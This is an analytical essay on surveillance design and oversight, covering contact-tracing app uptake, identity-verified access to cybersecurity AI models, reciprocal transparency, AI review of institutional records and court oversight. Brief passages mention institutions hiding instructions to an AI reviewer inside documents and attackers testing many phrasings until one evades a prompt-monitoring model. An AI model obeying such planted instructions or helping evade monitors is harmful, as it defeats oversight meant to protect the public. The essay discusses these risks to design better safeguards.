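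Two experiments from 2020 tested more directly how the operator and the technical design affect people's choices, by describing imaginary Covid contact-tracing apps and varying their features at random. Horvath, Banducci and James (2020), in *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, asked 1,504 people in Britain to choose between pairs of apps. Participants chose apps with a central database run by the National Health Service (NHS) 56 per cent of the time, and those with one run by the government 46 per cent of the time. Apps that kept data on people's phones did little better than the government's, at 48 per cent. Reminding participants about data breaches did not significantly change these choices.

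*Americans' perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Zhang, Kreps and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with about 2,000 Americans. Keeping data on phones raised people's stated likelihood of downloading an app by 5.4 percentage points. None of the five other features, including who developed the app and when it would expire, had a significant effect. The NHS may have an advantage in Britain that no American institution has.

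| What varied | Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding missing children or monitoring protests (NPI) | 71 |
| Person watched | Suspected terrorists or US citizens (YouGov) | 51 |
| Data taken | Public posts or medical records (YouGov) | 28 |
| Operator | NHS or UK government (Horvath and colleagues) | 10 |
| Where data stay | Phones or a central server (Zhang and colleagues) | 5 |

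The first three rows come from people rating items on a list, which may exaggerate the contrasts, so their exact numbers can't be compared with those from the experiments. But the differences for purpose and target are so much larger that these two factors probably matter more.

Evidence about safeguards is weaker. In the NPI survey, 57.5 per cent said their support would rise if their police department adopted the safeguards they had chosen, and the most popular choice was an independent external audit. NPI contrasts this with its test of persuasive messages, which changed opinions by less than five points. That comparison favours the safeguards, because NPI measured the effect of the messages but only asked people to predict the effect of the safeguards. In RAND's *Public Perceptions of U.S. Government Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, between 60 and 89 per cent of Americans called each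 of nine requirements for facial recognition important, including court orders for certain uses and the deletion of old images. This evidence is also weak, because respondents could call every requirement important without having to choose between them.

### What happened with contact-tracing apps

Contact-tracing apps are a better test, because people had to decide whether to use them. In a centralised system such as Singapore's TraceTogether, a server used infected people's contact records to work out whom to warn. Apple and Google's system did this on each user's phone, so the authorities never received a list of who had met whom.

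*Learning From the Past to Improve the Future* (Naous, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) compared the uptake of contact-tracing apps as of September 2021. Centralised apps had reached about 90 per cent of the population in Singapore, 47 per cent in France and 28 per cent in Australia. Apps using the Apple-Google design, which keeps data on phones, had reached 40 per cent in the UK, 39 per cent in Germany, 19 per cent in Switzerland and 16 per cent in Italy. These are too few countries to show that centralised apps attract more people, but keeping data on phones clearly did not guarantee high uptake.

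Other benefits of the apps seem to have made more difference. The French app had reached only 3 per cent of people by September 2020. Its successor could also store a Covid certificate, which people needed to enter restaurants from the summer of 2021 (paper certificates were also valid). In Singapore, *Predicting Public Uptake of Digital Contact Tracing During the COVID-19 Pandemic* puts voluntary uptake at about 40 per cent of residents after six months. The government later made the app or an electronic token compulsory for entry to many public places. The 90 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that people consented, or that they did not much mind learning the police could use the data.

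Something similar happened in England and Wales, whose app used the Apple-Google design. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, found that active users rose from about 13.5 million to 18 million after the government required visitors to some venues to leave their details, which they could do with the app. But the number of phones with contact tracing switched on peaked at only 13.9 million and had fallen to 10.6 million by September 2021. Naous and colleagues counted 26.8 million users that month, presumably from downloads. Evidently, millions of people found the app useful enough to install but chose not to use its contact tracing.

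The app still seems to have saved many lives. Kendall and colleagues estimate that its warnings prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths (plausible range 4,600 to 13,000) in the first year. The estimate depends on assumptions about how carefully people followed the warnings, but it has some support. After a change in the app's settings in October 2020 nearly tripled the number of warnings per case, the estimated share of infections prevented rose by a similar factor.

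The app is a good example of a system that achieved its purpose while revealing very little. This privacy also limited how well Kendall and colleagues could measure the app's effect, because they had only anonymous totals.

Privacy protection probably raised adoption of COVID-19 contact-tracing apps slightly in some places, but usefulness, compulsion and trust in the operator seem to have mattered more. Stated support also did not reliably predict use. *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* notes that early surveys suggested high support for the apps, but uptake in many countries was lower than expected.

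Voluntary uptake of surveillance helps against a virus even if many people refuse, but it would be nearly useless for finding plotters, because they would be the most likely to refuse. The public could still approve a compulsory system through elections and legislation, but individuals who disagreed could not opt out.

### Access in exchange for identification

An exchange can avoid this problem by giving people something only if they accept surveillance, since an attacker who refuses goes without a tool he wanted. This resembles Christiano's rule that people could use "heavy" technology only under supervision.

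AI companies began to apply the idea to cybersecurity in 2026. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal exploit them. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic then made Claude Fable 5 broadly available but blocked it from doing such dual-use work, and planned to expand a programme for verified users, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. OpenAI has an equivalent programme called Daybreak.

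An individual who wants Daybreak has to give up several things:

- She needs a paid plan and a physical security key, which protects her account if someone steals her password.
- She has to pass an identity check, which includes a government ID according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.
- She has to explain what work she wants to do, and may use the model only on systems she owns or has permission to test.
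- She accepts monitoring, which OpenAI lists among its controls in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

In return, the model refuses fewer of her requests. Customers on OpenAI's contract terms must also cover other people's losses, without limit, if someone uses their access to break the rules. Anthropic has required members of its programme to let it keep their data, which matters to security firms that handle their clients' secrets.

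Some people cannot make the exchange. OpenAI excludes anyone under 18 and does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic gives individual applicants only the lowest of its three tiers, so an independent researcher cannot get the tools for authorised attacks that an approved organisation can. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a forum user describes losing approved access through OpenAI's own error and then failing the new identity check. The user's story is unverified, but OpenAI's help page confirms that such an error occurred and says reapplying does not guarantee restored access.

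Most people can realistically refuse, because they can keep using ordinary ChatGPT and don't need to test networks for weaknesses. Refusing is harder for a freelance security tester whose competitors all have the better model. If companies began to require identification for capabilities that every programmer or student needed, someone who refused would soon lose her job or her place on a course. The exchange is therefore easiest to defend while companies withhold only a narrow set of dangerous capabilities and people can appeal against exclusion.

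Identity checks also have to restrict access to something attackers can't easily get elsewhere. Stolen accounts and capable open models make the checks less effective, and OpenAI says it does not expect them to prevent all misuse. Even so, stealing a verified identity takes more work than opening an anonymous account.

### Whether to have designs ready before a disaster

Bostrom wants states to consider building surveillance capacity before a catastrophe. Nielsen, more modestly, wants people to develop imaginative proposals now. He argues that if AI causes major disasters in the next decade or two, they will radically change which measures are politically realistic. Without such proposals, the public may get whatever the police or other powerful bodies have already designed.

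American opinion after the September 2001 attacks partly supports him. *Ctrl-Shift* cites the privacy scholar Alan Westin, who argued that public willingness to accept government use of personal data rose and fell with events such as those attacks and the Watergate scandal. In mid-September 2001, Pew found that 55 per cent of Americans thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, up from about 30 per cent in the late 1990s. By 2011 the figure had fallen to 40 per cent.

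A brief rise in public support after the September 11 attacks was enough to create surveillance powers that outlasted it. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance, 45 days after the attacks. Officials had wanted some of those powers for years, so they had proposals ready. Congress set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

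But fear does not make every measure popular. In June 2020, when Covid-19 had already killed more than 100,000 Americans, Zhang and colleagues found that only 42 per cent of respondents supported the government encouraging people to use contact-tracing apps. More supported temperature checks (62 per cent) and expanding traditional contact tracing by health workers (57 per cent). People may prefer familiar measures in a crisis, so designers have a reason to test restrained systems on smaller problems first.

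Critics reply that a government could seize a ready-made system and remove the restraints. The history of Total Information Awareness supports this fear. The Pentagon's research agency began the project in 2002 to look for terrorists in vast collections of personal records, and the project included research on privacy safeguards. Congress cut off its funding in 2003 after a public outcry. Journalists later reported that intelligence agencies had continued much of the data-mining work, but that the privacy research had ended.

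Preparing designs and draft laws is much safer than building the system, because publishing them gives a government no access to anyone's data, while a government can quickly repurpose cameras and databases that already exist. Preparation still shortens the work for a government that wants the search without the safeguards. Designers can reduce this risk by making the safeguards hard to separate from the search. In the search for the bank robber's phone, for example, no agency can read the records without the others' keys, so a government that wanted to drop that protection would have to collect the data again in another form.

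## Who would watch the watchers, and when a system could be trusted

Dividing a key among three agencies makes an improper search harder, but somebody still has to notice if the agencies start approving each other's requests too readily. One proposal, which its supporters call reciprocal transparency, is to give this job to the people under surveillance by letting them watch the agencies in return.

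### Cameras that point both ways

*The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of Brin's 1998 book, describes two cities of the near future where cameras sit on every lamp post and street crime has nearly vanished. In the first city, only the police see the pictures, while in the second, anyone can view any camera. There, a woman walking home checks that nobody is waiting around the corner, and an officer arresting a shoplifter takes care because strangers may be watching. The public can also see inside police headquarters, including the room where officers monitor the cameras, but not inside people's homes.

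Brin admits that readers may dislike both cities. He thought it was already too late to keep the cameras out, so the only remaining choice was who would control them. Cameras did spread, as he expected, but voters have since had some removed, and public opposition has stopped plans to scan people's phones. Surveillance is therefore less inevitable than he supposed.

*Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) describes five performances from 2001 in which the engineer Steve Mann tried watching from below. He and his students wore cameras and displays around the streets and shops of a Canadian city. Passers-by seldom minded seeing their own pictures. Shop staff often objected, especially in places with many surveillance cameras, such as casinos and jewellers. Many stopped objecting if the wearer seemed to be following a boss's orders or unable to turn the camera off. Staff apparently minded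 the challenge to their authority more than the photography, though the performances had no control group.

Recordings by ordinary people have exposed abuse. In 2020, Minneapolis police at first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident. A teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder.

Whether cameras prevent abuse is less clear. When David Yokum and colleagues randomly assigned body cameras among 2,224 police officers in Washington, DC, they found no detectable effect on the use of force or complaints. Barak Ariel and colleagues combined ten trials and found that officers used 37 per cent less force where they kept their cameras on as instructed, but 71 per cent more where they chose when to record. The researchers made this comparison after the trials, so other differences between the police forces may explain the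 result. Still, a camera seems a weak check on an officer who can choose when to record.

### Equal information and unequal power

Schneier (2008) objects in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* that equal information does not make people equally powerful. If a police officer demands your identification, he can search databases for your name, open a record on you or put you on a watch list. Seeing his identification gives you no comparable power over him.

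Schneier suggests thinking of existing power as an exponent that determines how much someone gains from information. For example, give an officer an exponent of 3 and a citizen an exponent of 1. With invented amounts of information, their advantages are:

| Situation | Officer's advantage | Citizen's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Little surveillance: each has 1 unit | 1³ = 1 | 1 |
| Only the officer watches: 4 units and 1 unit | 4³ = 64 | 1 |
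| Both watch: 4 units each | 4³ = 64 | 4 |

The citizen does better if she and the officer can both watch each other than if only he can watch her, but she is still much weaker relative to him than when there was little surveillance. Brin compares mutual surveillance with surveillance by the officer alone, because he thinks the cameras are coming anyway, while Schneier compares it with having little surveillance. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether a society can still refuse surveillance.

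Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replies that the exponent makes secrecy even more dangerous, since powerful people also gain the most from secrets. He says free societies deal with unequal power by setting elites against each other, as when regulators confront business owners. Individuals can also pool their influence in campaign groups. In the example, a group with an exponent of 2 would turn 4 units of information into an advantage of 16, well short of 64 but much better than 4.

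Brin adds that judges always dismiss charges against people arrested for recording the police. Simon Glik's case partly supports him. Boston police arrested Glik in 2007 for filming an arrest on his phone. A court dismissed the charges, and in 2011 a federal appeals court held that he had a constitutional right to film. But it took him nearly four years to establish that right, and few people would choose to go through that to record the police.

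The two writers largely agree about what should happen to officials. Schneier wants cameras on the police and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists. He describes a 17-year-old murder suspect, Erik Crespo, who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

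Schneier would not open ordinary people's lives in return, because that increases the government's advantage. Brin asks who would then decide which people are powerful enough to be watched, and he expects the powerful to write the definition and use its exceptions. That is a real danger, but a law can apply to named offices, so that nobody has to judge how powerful each person is. For example, a law can require police to record interrogations without anyone deciding whether a particular detective is powerful.

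Brin also compares society to a restaurant. Diners rarely eavesdrop because other diners would see them leaning over, whereas paper screens between the tables would let snoopers listen unseen. The comparison works for people in the same room, but someone who watches through a distant camera is as hidden as a snooper behind a screen. To deter snooping in the same way, a surveillance system would have to identify watchers to the people they had watched.

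Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, similarly proposes that people worry less about hiding their information and more about finding out who uses it. Residents of Estonia can already see which officials have consulted many of their government records. This would be a good defence against an officer who looks up his former girlfriend, but a police force cannot immediately tell a suspected bomber that it has looked him up.

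A later essay, also called *The Transparent Society*, argues that complete openness could prevent catastrophes. If someone discovered an easy way to make a virus that could wipe out humanity, biotechnology workers could watch each other and notice a colleague who read about the method or went to the laboratory at three in the morning. One reader replied that governments would let the people at the top keep their privacy, on grounds such as national security, while making everyone else visible.

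Even complete reciprocal transparency would have two problems. The people the system is meant to stop might learn a laboratory's methods from public pictures taken there. If homes stay private, as they do in Brin's second city, an attacker can work at home. Reciprocal transparency is therefore more useful for controlling officials than for finding attackers.

### AI that reviews an institution's records

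The public cannot watch a counterterrorism unit's investigations live, because the suspects would watch too. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of proposals from 2026, suggests that AI could do the watching on the public's behalf:

1. An institution regularly deposits its internal records in a sealed computer system run for an oversight body. No person can routinely read them.
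2. AI compares the records with the institution's public statements and normal procedures.
3. If it finds an inconsistency, it looks for further evidence and drops trivial cases.
4. It reports serious cases to human overseers, who need separate permission to see the documents.
5. The institution can reply by supplying more records.

Forethought gives the example of Britain's Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over false losses reported by its faulty Horizon accounting software. The Post Office told courts that Horizon was reliable while engineers were recording errors in it. A system that compared those claims with the engineers' records might have raised the alarm years earlier, but only if it had received the records, many of which belonged to a contractor, Fujitsu.

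The same method could check how officials use a surveillance system. The Kansas police chief who tracked his former girlfriend gave false reasons for his searches, but software could have scanned the log and flagged his repeated searches for the same two vehicles. This check would not need to reveal anything about the drivers.

If the institution under review chooses the AI model, it can try several and keep the most lenient. The oversight body should therefore choose the model, and publish a cryptographic commitment to it and its instructions before any records arrive, so that nobody can secretly replace them. The model could still be biased, for example by rating an agency's official prose as more credible than a prisoner's complaint. Testers could check for this bias by giving the model pairs of records that describe the same events in different styles.

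An institution might also deceive the model. Staff could leave out records, hide instructions to the model in documents, or use another AI to write false records that agree with each other. Forethought acknowledges that checking an institution that manipulates its data is much harder than checking a cooperative one.

False accusations are another risk. A system that read 10 million records a year and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would make 100 false accusations a year. Forethought suggests letting institutions respond with further evidence, which would help if they could do so before the accusation became public.

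Overseers that all use the same AI model could all miss the same violations. Suppose a court, an inspector general and a parliamentary committee each use AI that misses 10 per cent of violations. If their errors are independent, all three will miss a given violation only one time in 1,000. If they use the same model in the same way, all three will miss it one time in ten. If half of each model's misses come from a shared weakness, all three will miss it about one time in 20. Buying from different companies may not be enough, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

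Brin (2026) extends his argument to AI and proposes that AI systems hold each other accountable through competition, as rival lawyers and businesses do. Rival lawyers check each other well because they have opposing clients and a judge decides between them. Two AI reviewers would need a similar arrangement, such as rewarding one for finding violations and the other for finding errors in the accusations. People would still have to settle cases where the reviewers disagreed.

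Only a few companies build the most capable models, and some also sell to the agencies that need oversight. An overseer should therefore be able to run its model without the supplier's continuing permission and keep some human investigators who can work without the model. Forethought's suggestions for early tests avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers could try the method on internal documents from old cases that are now public, such as the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. An inspector general could also use AI to check whether an agency had good reasons for withholding documents from the public. Inspectors already have legal access to them, so this would not require collecting new data.

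### What a human rights court requires

After the Snowden revelations, campaigners and journalists challenged Britain's bulk interception of communications. The European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) found that the system violated the right to private life but did not reject bulk interception itself. 11KBW (2021), the chambers of a barrister who represented the government, explains that states have wide discretion in choosing what type of interception they need, but less in deciding whether its safeguards are adequate.

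The European Court of Human Rights identified three fundamental deficiencies. A government minister, rather than an independent body, approved the interception warrants. Warrant applications did not state the categories of search terms analysts would use. Analysts could also search for a particular person's email address without first getting internal approval.

The court requires "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorise interception at the start, when officials define its purpose and scope. Officials must also assess at each stage whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. Neerhut and Hutson explain in *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally incompatible with human rights law* that the court added two requirements to its earlier list of six. The law must now set out how an independent body will supervise the system and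 review the use of these powers afterwards.

These requirements are weaker than they sound. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) argues that the European Court of Human Rights turned minimum standards into little more than best practice, to be weighed in an overall assessment. One judge similarly warned in a separate opinion that no individual safeguard seemed to be mandatory, which would tempt "zealous secret services". This is a serious weakness because different safeguards prevent different failures. A good complaints tribunal cannot make up for surveillance whose purpose is unlimited, since most people will never know they have grounds to complain.

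Governments may also avoid safeguards by asking another country to intercept communications for them. In an opinion reproduced by Lexploria, some of the judges argued that the same protections should apply in these cases as when a state intercepts communications itself. The majority accepted Britain's rules for receiving foreign intelligence.

The case took eight years. Parliament had already replaced the law in 2016 with one that required a judge as well as a minister to approve such warrants. A court can therefore set standards for later systems, but it may be far too slow to stop a harmful one.

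### How well overseers have worked

The US court that supervises intelligence surveillance has more influence than its rejection rate alone suggests. It rejected only 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, but its presiding judge reported in 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantial changes in about 24 per cent of applications over a three-month period.

Judges can still be misled by what an agency leaves out. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general tried to examine the FBI's supporting files for 29 surveillance applications. Four files were missing, and he found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all 25 of the other applications. The court had approved the applications without seeing the files.

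Britain's experience is similar. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held some people's data for several years from late 2014. The independent commissioner who oversees MI5 learned how serious the problem was only after the agency reported it in 2019. These cases suggest that overseers can do useful work once they have the facts, but often depend on the agency they oversee to provide them.

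Overseers also need protection from the government they oversee. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of PCLOB, the US privacy board whose report had discredited the bulk collection of phone records. That left one member, too few for a quorum. He also dismissed about 17 inspectors general that month. A federal judge later ruled their removal unlawful but did not reinstate them. Later in 2025 the FBI closed an internal office that audited its use of surveillance powers.

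In 2026 the US surveillance court was still finding problems. It objected to the FBI's uncounted filters but let the surveillance continue. Dutch overseers have a stronger power. Since July 2024 they have been able to order intelligence agencies to stop certain cyber operations without having to persuade the government to act on a report, though the agencies can appeal to a court.

### Conditions for trust

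People would have good reason to trust a surveillance system only if it met seven conditions.

First, the law and the software should limit a surveillance system to the same narrow purpose, to prevent function creep. Software limits fail if someone can quietly change the list of things the system looks for, as critics of Apple's photo scanner feared. An older law can also override a legal promise, as happened with Singapore's contact-tracing app. Any change of purpose should therefore require a public vote as well as new software.

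Several independent keyholders should have to approve access to sensitive data, so that one dishonest official or agency cannot misuse it alone. They need different employers and different reasons to refuse, because three officials whom the same president can dismiss offer little more protection than one.

The system should also keep a log that the operator cannot secretly alter, to stop officials from hiding abuse. It can give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint, then send the latest fingerprint to outside bodies every hour. Changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint, so they would no longer match the outside bodies' copies. The log must cover every way of accessing the data, including tools like the FBI's filters, and somebody has to read it.

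Independent testers should measure and publish error rates to guard against a system that misses attackers or flags too many innocent people. If testers plant 300 dangerous cases and the system catches them all, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than one in 100. They would need about 3,000 cases without a miss to be equally confident that it misses no more than one in 1,000.

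A person should review an alarm before it leads to serious consequences, and anyone wrongly accused should be able to challenge the result and get compensation. These safeguards protect people from errors that remain after testing. People should be able to complain even if they only suspect that they were under surveillance, as Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal already allows.

The system's authority should expire unless legislators renew it, so that an emergency measure doesn't become permanent by neglect. Collection has to stop on the expiry date, unlike under Section 702.

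Finally, an outside body should be able to switch the system off if the government captures it or refuses to correct abuses. That body needs its own budget and technical staff, and members whom the government cannot easily dismiss. It also needs physical control over something the system requires, such as one of its keys, because a legal order alone may not stop a government that is already ignoring the law.

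### Three systems compared

Encrypted DNA screening checks orders for dangerous sequences, monitoring of AI users looks for misuse in their prompts, and Bostrom's imaginary freedom tag records nearly everything its wearer does. They compare as follows:

| Condition | Encrypted DNA screening | Monitoring of AI users | Freedom tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Yes | Only if limited to mass-casualty threats | No |
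| Independent keyholders | Yes, if separate bodies hold the keys | No, the company sees the prompts | Possible for viewing recordings |
| Log the operator cannot alter | Practical | Practical, but companies control their logs | Possible |
| Published error rates | Some tests exist | Mostly companies' own tests | None |
| Human review and redress | Experts review matches, and customers can explain | Partial review and weak appeals | Officers may intervene before any appeal |
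| Expiry | Easy to add | Easy to add | Difficult once the police depend on it |
| Outside off switch | Practical | Would need a regulator | Vulnerable to the system's operators |
| Verdict | Could be trustworthy soon | Could be trustworthy if narrow | Not trustworthy |

DNA screening comes closest to a system that could be trusted, mainly because it does so little. Someone could delay a competitor's research by secretly adding a harmless gene to the hazard list, but the supplier's expert would see that the order looked harmless and might ask why it was flagged. The system still needs outside checks of its hazard list, regular tests and a way for customers to appeal. If an overseer switched it off, suppliers should return to ordinary screening so that dangerous orders did not go through unchecked.

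AI companies' present monitoring does not meet the conditions. The same company writes the rules, runs the search, keeps the log and hears most appeals. A narrower arrangement could be much better. The law would allow automatic checks for credible threats to life and for help with mass-casualty weapons, require companies to delete other monitoring data quickly, and let an independent body test the software and hear appeals. The company would still process every prompt, so users would need that body to check that the company kept no secret copy. A general search for bad behaviour should fail the conditions even with good auditors, because its purpose has no clear limit.

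The freedom tag fails however well it is engineered, because judges, journalists, legislators and overseers would wear tags too, and whoever controlled the recordings could learn what they planned to do about abuse. A government could exempt them, but this would create the privileged group that critics of reciprocal transparency expect, and an attacker who joined that group could avoid surveillance.

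In Bostrom's variant, the authorities could identify the wearer only if at least ten of a hundred randomly chosen citizens wanted an investigation. This helps less than it seems to, because it would protect unpopular groups least, and they need it most. If each citizen decides independently and has a 5 per cent chance of being suspicious of a harmless person, about 3 per cent of harmless people would be exposed. If prejudice raises that chance to 10 per cent for members of an unpopular group, about 55 per cent of the group's harmless members would be exposed.

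If a weapon that anyone could make at home threatened to end civilisation, people might still choose the freedom tag as the lesser danger. But they would be accepting a system they had little reason to trust, and they should not assume the emergency had made it safe.

### Where the conditions conflict

Secrecy can make a detection system harder to evade, but it can also prevent an audit. If DNA screeners hide their list of hazards from attackers, the public cannot check that everything on it is a hazard. A reasonable compromise is to publish the software and the rules for adding an entry, let specialists from several independent bodies inspect the list, and publish overall error rates without saying which hazards the system missed. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler argues that being more open about a system's design and operation gives more assurance to people who distrust each other.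 That is true, but the public still has to trust the specialists about what remains secret.

The conflict is worse for AI that monitors prompts. An attacker with a copy of the model could privately test thousands of phrasings of a request until one escaped detection, so publishing the model would make it much less effective. Auditors would have to examine it in private, and the public would see only their test results.

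A permanent log also conflicts with privacy, because a list of everyone investigated is itself sensitive. The operator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry and keep the entries encrypted, then delete those about innocent people once auditors have checked them and the time for complaints has passed. The fingerprints would still make earlier tampering detectable, but nobody could reopen a deleted case if evidence of abuse emerged later.

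Extra keyholders can cause dangerous delays. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an improper request and a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable for a proper one. If there are three keyholders and all must agree, only 0.1 per cent of improper requests succeed, but about 14 per cent of proper ones stall. If there are five and any three are enough, about 0.9 per cent of improper requests succeed and only about 0.1 per cent of proper ones stall. The second arrangement would suit requests about an attack that might happen within hours, while a request to search old records can wait until every keyholder is available.

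An off switch creates a similar problem, since a plotter who bribed or threatened its holder could disable the system before an attack. Requiring several people to agree would make this harder, but it would also help a government keep an abusive system running, because the government would need to win over only a few of them to block a shutdown. The number of people who must agree should depend on how much risk a temporary shutdown would add. Suppliers could go back to ordinary DNA screening for a week with little added risk, so one independent body should be able to suspend the encrypted system by itself.
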